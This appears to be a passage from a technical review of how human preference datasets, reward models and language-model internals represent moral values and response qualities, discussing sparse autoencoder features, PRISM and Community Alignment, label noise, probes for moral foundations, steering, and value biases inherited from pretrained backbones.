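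Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found little variation in models' answers to moral questionnaires and only weak links with related measures. If a model gives almost the same answer every time, the correlations among its answers are mostly noise. A model could also match average human scores exactly and still lack the human factors. For example, in the human sample used for *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), 1,282 Norwegians scored loyalty, authority and purity five to seven points below care and fairness, on scales from 6 to 36. A model can learn to reproduce that gap without reproducing how Norwegians differ from one another. Survey answers are also a poor guide to a model's internal representations, in which both Yu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, find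 distinct directions for the moral foundations.

### What the counts can be used for

A developer can use the lists of factors as checklists, writing pairs of responses that differ in care, equality, proportionality, loyalty or respect for property and checking whether the reward model's score changes with each. Comparing lists helps because a developer who used only the MFQ would not test for reciprocity or courage. Preference data may also fail to separate concerns that are correlated. Americans who score high on care tend to score high on fairness, so American annotators' choices may not show which of the two they were following.

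These counts describe how people differ, so none of them is a target for the number of directions in a reward model. In *Is it good to cooperate?*, anthropologists examined records of 60 societies and found that the seven cooperative behaviours were considered good wherever the records included a moral judgement of them. If all annotators agreed that helping one's family is good, their judgements of it would produce no factor, but a reward model that ignored it would still be badly wrong.

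Two concerns that form one factor can still be separate grounds for a judgement. People who value care may nearly always value fairness too, in which case questionnaire answers about the two would form a single factor. But each of these people would still feel the two concerns conflict when a teacher raises a struggling pupil's exam mark out of sympathy, because the act is caring but unfair. A reward model with one direction for both concerns could not represent that conflict.

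The questionnaires also leave out most of what annotators compare. They have no items on the accuracy of an answer, whether code runs or the length of a summary, and these qualities may decide more comparisons in a preference dataset than loyalty or purity do.

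## What preference datasets record

A reward model can learn about a value from a comparison only if the two responses differ on that value and the annotator reacts to the difference. A comparison between two equally honest responses carries no information about how much honesty matters, and neither does one where the annotator overlooked a falsehood in one of the responses.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a dataset's measurable and expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the features on which the dataset's paired responses differ, and researchers can find them before anyone has labelled the pairs. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response annotators chose.

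The labels alone don't show whether annotators noticed a difference. If annotators split evenly, the responses may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that is hard to spot. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of picking a response divided by the chance of not picking it) as

log-odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that a careful reader would find, β is the attention the comparison gets, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. A small Δ produces the same labels as a small β, and Xing proves that no number of labels can separate value, attention and default. When attention is low, the number of labels needed to learn which response is better grows as 1/β², so a flaw that gets a tenth of the attention takes about 100 times as many labels to learn.

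Uneven attention can also distort the ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C, and most annotators get every pair right. But because the gap between B and C is much easier to see than the others, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choices ranks B above A.

### How sparse autoencoders find features

Earlier studies of preference data usually tested attributes that researchers had listed in advance, such as length or politeness. Movva and colleagues wanted a method that could find attributes nobody had listed.

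A general-purpose text model from OpenAI first turns each response in a pair into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a vector that contains information about how the two texts differ, but its individual entries have no obvious meaning.

A sparse autoencoder makes such vectors easier to interpret. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns the vector into a list of feature values, most of them zero. The decoder has one direction for each feature, and it rebuilds the original vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives a common training objective:

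‖x − decode(encode(x))‖² + λ‖encode(x)‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector x. The second adds up the absolute feature values and multiplies the total by a constant λ, so training favours explanations that use few features. Researchers developed the method for the internal activations of neural networks. These networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Autoencoders for that purpose often have tens of thousands of features.

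Movva and colleagues use only 32 features. Instead of using the penalty, they keep the largest values, so that an average of four features are active per pair. The values can be negative. If one feature tracks emojis and another tracks refusals, values of +2 and −1 would mean that response A has more emojis and response B is more of a refusal.

Principal components could also summarise these differences, but they are hard to name because nearly every pair has some amount of each component. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal components, they could accurately describe an average of 4.9 of the 32 components, compared with 19.6 of the 32 sparse features.

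A sparse autoencoder can still merge distinct attributes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstructing the data does not reliably separate two features that always occur together. For example, if every honest response in a dataset were also polite, one feature could represent both honesty and politeness.

### From features to expressed preferences

A language model names a feature by reading five pairs of responses with high values for that feature and describing how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each pair fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values.

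The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + cz + gℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, c and g are fitted numbers. Including ℓ keeps a feature from being counted as a preference merely because it tends to occur in longer responses. A feature counts as an expressed preference if c differs from zero at a significance level of 0.05 divided by the number of features tested. This association doesn't prove that the feature caused the choice.

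Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The Reddit data uses upvotes on comments instead of annotators' choices, and Tulu 3 is a mixture assembled to train an open model. PRISM and Community Alignment were built to capture differences in values.

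| Dataset | Features with a reliable description | Features that predict choices | Share of reward model's signal | A strong effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | 93% | refuses the request, −31 points |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 70% | prose instead of lists, −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 30% | engages with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 77% | informative answer of several sentences, +44 |
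| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 65% | concise, direct advice, +31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | not reported | fulfils a harmful request, −34 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | not reported | coherent, fluent language, +43 |

The fourth column compares how well the sparse features and a reward model trained on the same data predict the annotators' choices. The measure is AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The sparse features average 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average across the five datasets, the features achieve 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The full embeddings achieve only 77 per cent, so part of the loss occurs before the autoencoder.

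The features also match some of the reasons annotators give. Many annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. In a sample of these explanations, 60 per cent mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33 per cent for four random inactive features.

An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings could predict in six datasets. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked a language model to list possible reasons for each of 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, which produced nearly 5,000 distinct preferences. A subset of 21 captured more than 89 per cent of the variation between individuals. The counts differ partly because the first study measured how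 well concepts predict choices, while the second measured differences between people.

### Preferences that change sign

Some features raise a response's win rate in one dataset and lower it in another. Movva and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from each dataset and had a language model mark which response in each pair showed a given feature more. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF, and an informal tone raises it on Chatbot Arena but lowers it in PRISM. Reddit users prefer comments that take a critical stance and stress harmful consequences, while annotators in Community Alignment prefer responses that don't.

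The datasets conflict most seriously over safety. Voters on Chatbot Arena overwhelmingly chose unsafe answers over refusals in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF preferred responses that did not go along with harmful requests.

Developers often train on several datasets at once, and opposite preferences can then cancel. If jokes raised the win rate by eight points in one half of a mixture and lowered it by eight in the other, a regression on the whole mixture would find no effect. The count of dimensions would fall by one even though jokes influenced choices in both halves. A reward model could learn both preferences only if something in the text, such as the style of the prompt, indicated which applied.

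### PRISM and its correlated attributes

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's ratings of language model answers to what they say they value. The researchers recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who first filled in a survey about themselves and the behaviour they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers instructed the models to write no more than 50 words, to reduce the effect of length on the ratings.

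Participants rated the same attributes in three ways. In the survey, they rated how important each one was in general. After each conversation, they rated how well their chosen model had done on each attribute and how much that attribute had influenced their choice.

Fluency, factuality and helpfulness formed a cluster in these ratings, so participants who rated their chosen model highly on one tended to rate it highly on the others. The survey showed a similar cluster and a separate one of values, creativity and personalisation. Nearly everyone called the first three important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Opinions on whether a model should reflect the user's values varied widely around an average of 54.

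For most attributes, participants who thought the model had done well on the attribute also said that it had influenced their choice. This link was much weaker for safety, which suggests that safer responses may gain only a small advantage. What participants said was important to them in general also poorly predicted the ratings they gave after conversations. Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations, including that people overstate how much they care about safety and that few of the conversations raised a safety issue. The second explanation would mean that PRISM contains little evidence about how people choose when safety is at stake.

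The clustering of fluency, factuality and helpfulness ratings is weak evidence that the three are a single dimension. Kirk and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings across conversations before computing the correlations, so a generous rater would have high averages on all three. Participants also rated only the model they had liked best, and a good overall impression can raise every rating. Testing whether fluent responses are more factual would require ratings of the rejected responses and independent fact-checking. Some datasets do include ratings of every response on each attribute.

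### Community Alignment and its varied responses

Even a perfectly representative group of annotators can't reveal a preference between different values if all the candidate responses express similar ones. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses written to contrast along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

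People in every country held a wide range of preferences, but answers from the 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied less. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41 per cent of the human preference scores. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15 per cent of cases.

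To increase variety, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival response rose from 30 to 53 per cent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

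They then tested whether the variety affects what models learn. They took the prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge pick whichever response better fitted a chosen value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on ordinary responses barely moved a model toward the value. Win rates against the original model stayed close to chance, even with PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 models. Fine-tuning on the varied responses from a single model raised win rates to about 70 to 90 per cent. The judge applied the same standard in every condition, so the difference came from the responses. It also graded the results, so the exact win rates depend on how it interprets each value.

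The Community Alignment dataset uses this method and has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. Of these comparisons, 66 per cent are in languages other than English. Annotators choose among four responses. In the opening turn, three come from the diversifying prompt and one is an ordinary answer. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement directly. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and the extra data per person helps researchers fit weights for individual annotators.

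The features that Movva and colleagues found reflect this design. PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Those in Community Alignment differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or stress tradition, community or the environment. Community Alignment also has the most expressed preferences of the seven datasets, perhaps partly because it is the largest and smaller effects become significant in a larger sample. At least three features in Chatbot Arena shift the win rate by five points or more without being significant, while at least one feature in Community Alignment is significant with a shift of two points or less.

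### Do few predictive features mean few values?

The small counts are partly a result of the method, because an autoencoder with 32 features can't find more than 32. When Movva and colleagues increased the limit to 128, the number of non-redundant features in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. They chose 32 because larger autoencoders didn't predict choices any better and produced more duplicates.

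Inverse Constitutional AI finds features that the method of Movva and colleagues misses. It prompts a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices, then groups similar ones. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues put the top ten features from each method into one regression. In total, 34 of their 50 features and 21 of the 50 Inverse Constitutional AI principles remained significant.

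The HH-RLHF results are also evidence against a short list, because the sparse features achieve only 30 per cent of the reward model's signal. Most of what the reward model learned is therefore missing from the list. Some of the missing signal may depend on the prompt, which the method leaves out. Correctness is another gap, since the researchers removed factual questions and doubt that text embeddings capture it.

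Label noise makes weak preferences harder to detect. If a fraction ρ of the labels is flipped at random, every difference in win rate shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software that flags suspicious labels to estimate noise at 1.4 per cent for PKU-SafeRLHF, 39 per cent for HH-RLHF and 48 per cent for the Reddit data. If 39 per cent of labels were flipped at random, a true difference of ten points would appear as 2.2, and detecting it would take about 20 times more comparisons than with clean labels.

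The rate of purely random errors in HH-RLHF must be lower than 39 per cent. If 39 per cent of the labels were flipped at random, no predictor could exceed an AUC of 0.61, but the reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on their filtered version reached 0.79. Pan and colleagues treat each response separately, so some flagged labels may belong to good responses that lost to better ones.

Similar candidate responses reduce the number of dimensions a dataset records, even when the labels are clean. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that learning is slower when the responses are close in value and when few chains of comparisons connect them. If no comparison or chain of comparisons links religious replies to a bereaved user with secular ones, we can't tell from the data which kind people prefer.

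The statistical rule for choosing features also affects how many are counted. Some methods add a penalty for large coefficients to the regression, and such a penalty can drop one of two attributes that nearly always rise together. The final version of *What's in My Human Feedback?* has no such penalty and tests features one at a time. This can raise the count, because two features that track the same preference can both be significant. Community Alignment, for example, has two separate features for prose without lists or outlines.

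A feature can predict preferences without being a value. In Community Alignment, responses that stress environmental sustainability lose 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The annotators probably disliked the irrelevance, since in the examples people who asked for help with formal clothes or a first website got advice about the environment instead. A reward model could nevertheless learn to penalize responses about sustainability even when the question is about it.

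Rare cases with high stakes are the easiest to miss. If a value decides only one comparison in 1,000, learning it perfectly would raise overall accuracy by just 0.05 percentage points, and an autoencoder would gain little by devoting one of its 32 features to it. Yet a small number of labels can determine how a reward model treats an important value. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. The reward model's accuracy on the safety part of a benchmark rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its performance on the other parts stayed about the same.

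## What language models represent about morality before reward training

A reward model's backbone learns from ordinary text before it is trained on any preference comparisons. If the backbone already represents care and fairness along the same direction, the reward model starts with the two merged. If it represents them along separate directions but the reward model treats them alike, the distinction was lost later, possibly because of the preference data, the reward head, or the changes reward training made to the backbone.

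### How a linear probe works

Researchers often look for separate directions with linear probes. To build a probe for care, a researcher gathers sentences about helping or hurting someone and similar sentences with no moral content, runs them all through the model, and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits a vector u and a constant b so that

P(care) = σ(u·h + b)

is high for the moral sentences and low for the neutral ones. A reward head computes the same kind of sum, but a probe's labels record what a sentence is about instead of which response someone preferred. If the probe also works on new sentences, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect care.

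The vector u is also a direction, so two probes can be compared by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the dot product of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even 0.2 indicates some overlap.

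### Six directions with something in common

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty, at each layer of OLMo-2 1B. This small open model from the research institute Ai2 had no chat or preference training. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, syntax and topic. The probes were trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other eight. For every foundation, the probe for at least one layer reached 100 per cent accuracy, but with only 16 test sentences the true accuracy could be as low as 79 per cent.

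At layer 7, the mean cosine between the six directions was 0.26, ranging from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. Reblitz-Richardson then built six probes in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013, so the method alone doesn't produce the overlap. When these six non-moral concepts shared one pool of neutral sentences instead of using matched ones, their mean cosine rose to 0.53, because all the probes were partly learning to recognise the same pool.

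The component that the moral directions share may not be specific to morality. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run a matched control with charged sentences that have no moral content.

The study also counts effective dimensions with the 90 per cent rule and gets 5 at every layer. This is the highest possible count, because PCA subtracts the average of the six directions, so the resulting vectors sum to zero and span at most five dimensions. Six random directions would also give 5, so Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the count rules out collapse but not unrelated directions. However, six nearly identical directions with small random differences would give 5 too, so the cosines are needed to rule out collapse as well. Merged directions would have cosines near 1 and unrelated ones near 0, and 0.26 is clearly different from both.

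The directions are imprecise because each probe fits 2,049 numbers to 64 sentences, which many different vectors would separate perfectly. Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 training pairs 200 times and refitted the probes each time. From layer 6 on, the new directions nearly always had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original ones. This noise pulls the cosines between foundations toward zero. If each estimate had a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction and the errors were independent, a measured cosine of 0.26 would mean a true value of 0.26 / 0.8², or about 0.41.

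Changing the sentences had a much larger effect. Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions in a larger OLMo model from 30 vignettes, five per foundation, that psychologists had written and validated. Each direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the one computed for the same foundation from the original sentences. Five vignettes is a very small sample, but the direction found for a foundation such as care evidently depends a good deal on the sentences used to find it.

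The study found no sign of the split between individualising and binding foundations, but its test was too weak to show whether it exists. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the predicted split fitted best, the p-value would be 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. In OLMo-2 1B, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten.

The overlap between the foundations appears early in pretraining. The mean cosine between them was 0.06 before training, 0.34 after 5,000 steps and 0.29 after 36,000. A 7-billion-parameter model and one with a different architecture gave similar results, but Ai2 trained both on similar text.

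### When two foundations conflict

A nurse who breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller acts with care but defies authority. For each of the 15 pairs of moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson used 20 scenarios like this and trained a probe. If the model represented such dilemmas simply as care plus authority, their direction would lie in the plane of the care and authority directions.

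On average, 11.8 per cent of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, measured at the layer where this share was largest. For planes of two other foundations, the figure was 4.4 per cent, which suggests that the dilemmas are related to their own foundations. Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the other 88 per cent or so, which lies outside the plane of the dilemma's own foundations, as information about the conflict itself, such as the trade-off between the two concerns.

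Some of the remainder is probably style, since the dilemmas are short narratives and the foundation sentences are plain statements. The dilemmas formed their own cluster when Reblitz-Richardson compared the full directions, but not when the comparison used only the space of the six foundations. Training on just 16 pairs per dilemma also adds noise to the remainder. If part of the remainder concerns the conflict, a reward head could give that part its own weight, so the score for the nurse's act could depend on more than a fixed credit for care minus a fixed penalty for defiance.

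### Larger models and causal tests

Yu and colleagues looked for five moral foundations in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. The 14 models have 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers computed a direction for each foundation without probes, by taking the average activation over about 200 moral scenarios and subtracting the average over scenarios that only break a social convention. They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

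In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation tended to lie further along its direction than the comparison posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Even in the model with the clearest separation, a random post about a foundation ranked above a random comparison post only 66 per cent of the time. Real posts are evidently harder to separate than sentences written as matched pairs.

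Loyalty and authority were close together in every model. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between them was 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. They are also the closest pair in Reblitz-Richardson's main results, though with a cosine of 0.33 they are still far from identical. If a reward model fails to distinguish loyalty from authority, the problem may therefore come from its backbone, unless the Reddit labels themselves don't clearly separate the two. Care and sanctity were distinct from the other values in nearly all the models, so a reward model that fails to distinguish either of them from the rest probably lost the distinction during reward training.

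Instruction tuning increased the gap for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the gaps for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Some developers build reward models on instruction-tuned backbones, which may therefore separate the foundations better or worse than their pretrained versions.

A direction can separate texts without affecting what the model does. Yu and colleagues tested for an effect by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model processes a prompt:

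h′ = h + αv

Yu and colleagues varied the steering strength α between −20 and +20 per cent of the activations' usual length and recorded the model's answers to the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell almost linearly with α. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so the steering had not simply disrupted the models. Steering with ten sparse autoencoder features per foundation usually had a larger effect. These effects are somewhat inflated because they chose the layer with the strongest response for each foundation.

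Even when steering toward a value changes that value's score, it may also change the others. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for four values in answers about climate policy: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics toward the future. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions from probes had pairwise cosines below 0.20, while directions made for steering had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. One way to make a steering direction was to prompt the model to emphasise one value and average the change in its activations.

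These cosines imply very different counts of dimensions for the same values in the same model. Without centring, the participation ratio is at least 3.5 for the four probe directions but between 1.3 and 1.6 for the steering directions. The probe directions were also nearly at right angles to the steering directions. A direction that detects a value well may therefore predict poorly what happens when that value changes.

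In a smaller Llama model, ordinary steering increased emphasis on the intended value by only 5.9 percentage points more than on the others, as judged in comparisons with unsteered answers. Correcting for the overlap between the directions raised the difference to 14.0 points. Steering can therefore shift the values partly independently, but the effect is modest.

### One axis of pleasantness

An earlier result seemed to suggest a much simpler representation. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used pairs of everyday scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness, such as eating a sour apple and eating a laundry pod. They embedded the scenarios with an OpenAI model and ran PCA on the embeddings, using the rankings only afterwards to determine which end of the first component was the pleasant one and where to set the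 threshold.

That single component identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.9 per cent of new pairs, compared with an earlier 74.6 per cent for BERT-large, an older language model trained on the rankings. Accuracy rose with more components, and the study's best result was 81.8 per cent with 300.

One component did so well partly because the dataset's designers chose scenarios that differed in pleasantness, which made pleasantness likely to be a main source of variation. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that using such a dataset is a form of supervision. Pleasantness is also only a small part of morality, since a flattering lie can be pleasant and a fair punishment painful.

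One axis of pleasantness and several moral directions can exist in the same embedding. Suppose each moral foundation's direction is a unit vector with one part shared by all the foundations and one part of its own. If the cosine between every pair of directions is 0.26, the shared part has a length of √0.26 (0.51) and the separate part a length of √0.74 (0.86). Suppose also that the texts in a sample have a variance of 9 along the shared direction and 1 along each of five others. The first principal component then accounts for 9/14 of the variance, or 64 per cent, but a probe or a reward head can still use the other five directions.

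The common part could be related to pleasantness, but neither study of moral foundations shows this. Yu and colleagues' scenarios are some evidence against explaining every foundation by pleasantness. Their loyalty scenarios were worded more positively than the social-convention scenarios, and their authority scenarios more negatively, so a shared negative tone can't account for all five directions.

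Word meanings have a similar structure. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) used antonyms to build 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in two Llama models. The first principal component of these axes ran roughly from good to bad. The first three components together explained more than 45 per cent of the variance in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter model. If the axes had been at right angles to one another, three components would have explained about 9 per cent.

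The overlap also affected the model's behaviour. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Kozlowski and Boutyline moved a word's representation along one axis, and the model's judgements of that word on other axes shifted roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, these shifts averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

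Model representations of emotion also have a leading axis. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), the first component of six emotion directions had a median correlation of 0.90 with human ratings of pleasantness, though each correlation uses only six emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a pleasantness axis in two open models, but its direction was inconsistent across layers. A pleasantness direction from the middle of a backbone may therefore not match the one at the final layer, whose embedding the reward head uses.

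### Values inherited from the backbone

Backbones also differ in which values they favour, and reward models can inherit these differences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each one 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how it ranked possible one-word answers. They then used a dictionary developed by psychologists to sort the words into agency, which covers individual goals such as success and freedom, and communion, which covers relationships such as love and family.

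The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For example, one developer trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom".

Llama and Gemma reward models also ranked words linked to moral foundations differently. For questions about the best thing, Llama models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while Gemma models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the care difference clearly reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect something other than approval, such as how readily a model produces those words.

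The split between agency and communion exists before reward training. Christian and colleagues found it in the word probabilities of both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned models. They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, training a model π₁ on a reward r with a Kullback-Leibler penalty produces a model π₂ whose probabilities are proportional to π₁ × exp(βr), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Any two language models therefore define a reward, up to a scale and a constant:

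r = log π₂ − log π₁

With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, this reward is positive for words that are more probable under Llama than under Gemma. Christian and colleagues weighted it by each word's average probability, so that words improbable under both models had little influence. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models.

To test whether preference data removes the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, researchers trained new ones on both backbones with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third backbone, Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap from the other two did not close even with the largest dataset tested.

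A Llama reward model can respond to both agency and communion but give agency more weight, so these gaps do not mean that a dimension is missing. Preference data may provide little information about how to weigh freedom against love, in which case reward models with different weights for the two could fit the data about equally well. The backbone can influence which weights training produces.

One-word answers are very different from the responses that reward models normally score, and the new reward models were small, with backbones of 2 to 3 billion parameters. But larger models may also inherit the difference. In the comparison of language models, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size for both Llama and Gemma.

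## What probes and sparse features find inside reward models

A probe can detect an attribute in a reward model's embedding even when that attribute has almost no effect on the score. Fluency is an example in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ("Skywork" below), an open reward model with a single score. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in fluency, and took the average difference between their embeddings as the fluency direction. The directions from two halves of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.94, so the embedding represents fluency clearly. But the fluency direction had a cosine of −0.04 with the reward head w, compared with 0.49 for helpfulness and 0.42 for safety, so moving along it hardly changes the score.

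### Six attributes that probes can decode

MRMBench, the benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations*, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF and the rest from HelpSteer. A linear probe predicts each label from the reward model's embedding. Each attribute has two labels in the easy version, such as harmful and harmless, and three in the hard version, such as severely harmful, slightly harmful and harmless.

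| Accuracy in per cent | GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | Eurus-RM-7B | RM-Mistral-7B | RM-Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct baseline | Most common label's share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (easy) | 90.9 | 82.2 | 67.3 | 54.5 | 80.4 | 53.1 |
| Helpfulness (easy) | 71.1 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| Correctness (easy) | 72.6 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 60.4 |
| Coherence (easy) | 69.9 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
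| Complexity (easy) | 91.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| Verbosity (easy) | 82.2 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| Average, easy version | 79.6 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 67.0 |
| Average, hard version | 67.0 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 62.0 | 51.4 |

No model ranked high on every attribute. GPM-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average and the best harmlessness score but scored lower than some others on coherence, while RM-Mistral-7B did well on correctness and poorly on harmlessness. *Probing Preference Representations* suggests that this may be because preference data concentrates on some attributes or because training balances them badly.

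Some of the high scores may only reflect uneven labels. About 87 per cent of the training responses for complexity are labelled "basic", and five different reward models scored exactly 90.9 per cent on that attribute, as we would expect if all five classifiers always answered "basic". Harmlessness is more informative, because its two labels are about equally common and the scores range from 54.5 to 90.9 per cent.

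Low scores can mislead too, because a probe's accuracy is only a lower limit on what the embedding contains. RM-Mistral-7B scored 67.3 per cent on harmlessness with two labels but 79.3 per cent with three. Merging the two harmful labels in the three-label answers would give at least 79.3 per cent on the two-label task. The embedding must therefore contain more information about harm than the lower score suggests, and the classifier, which trained for a single pass through the data, failed to extract it.

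MRMBench trained ten reward models on two backbones, using between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, and used each to train a policy. For every attribute, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. More data and a larger backbone probably improved both, so the correlation does not show that the reward models' scores depended on the attribute.

The same researchers tried to identify which attributes a particular score relies on. They measured the distance from a response's embedding to the typical embeddings for each label, and treated a short distance as a sign of reliance. During policy training, ignoring responses that were far from all the typical embeddings raised the win rate from 57.3 to 62.5 per cent, so a long distance is a useful warning that a score may be unreliable. But the calculation never uses w, so it can't show which attributes influenced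 the score.

### Directions for different qualities overlap

Nadaf used reward-lens to compare Skywork with ArmoRM, which scores responses on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. The test pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, and covered helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

In Skywork, the cosines between the directions for these four qualities range from 0.53 to 0.92. Without centring, four unit vectors with cosines in that range have a participation ratio between 1.2 and 1.9. ArmoRM's cosines range from 0.34 to 0.95, which gives a participation ratio between 1.2 and 2.3. The two ranges overlap, so these figures do not show that ArmoRM separates the qualities more than Skywork does. If the directions come from preferred and rejected responses, they will also share whatever separates good responses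 from bad ones in general.

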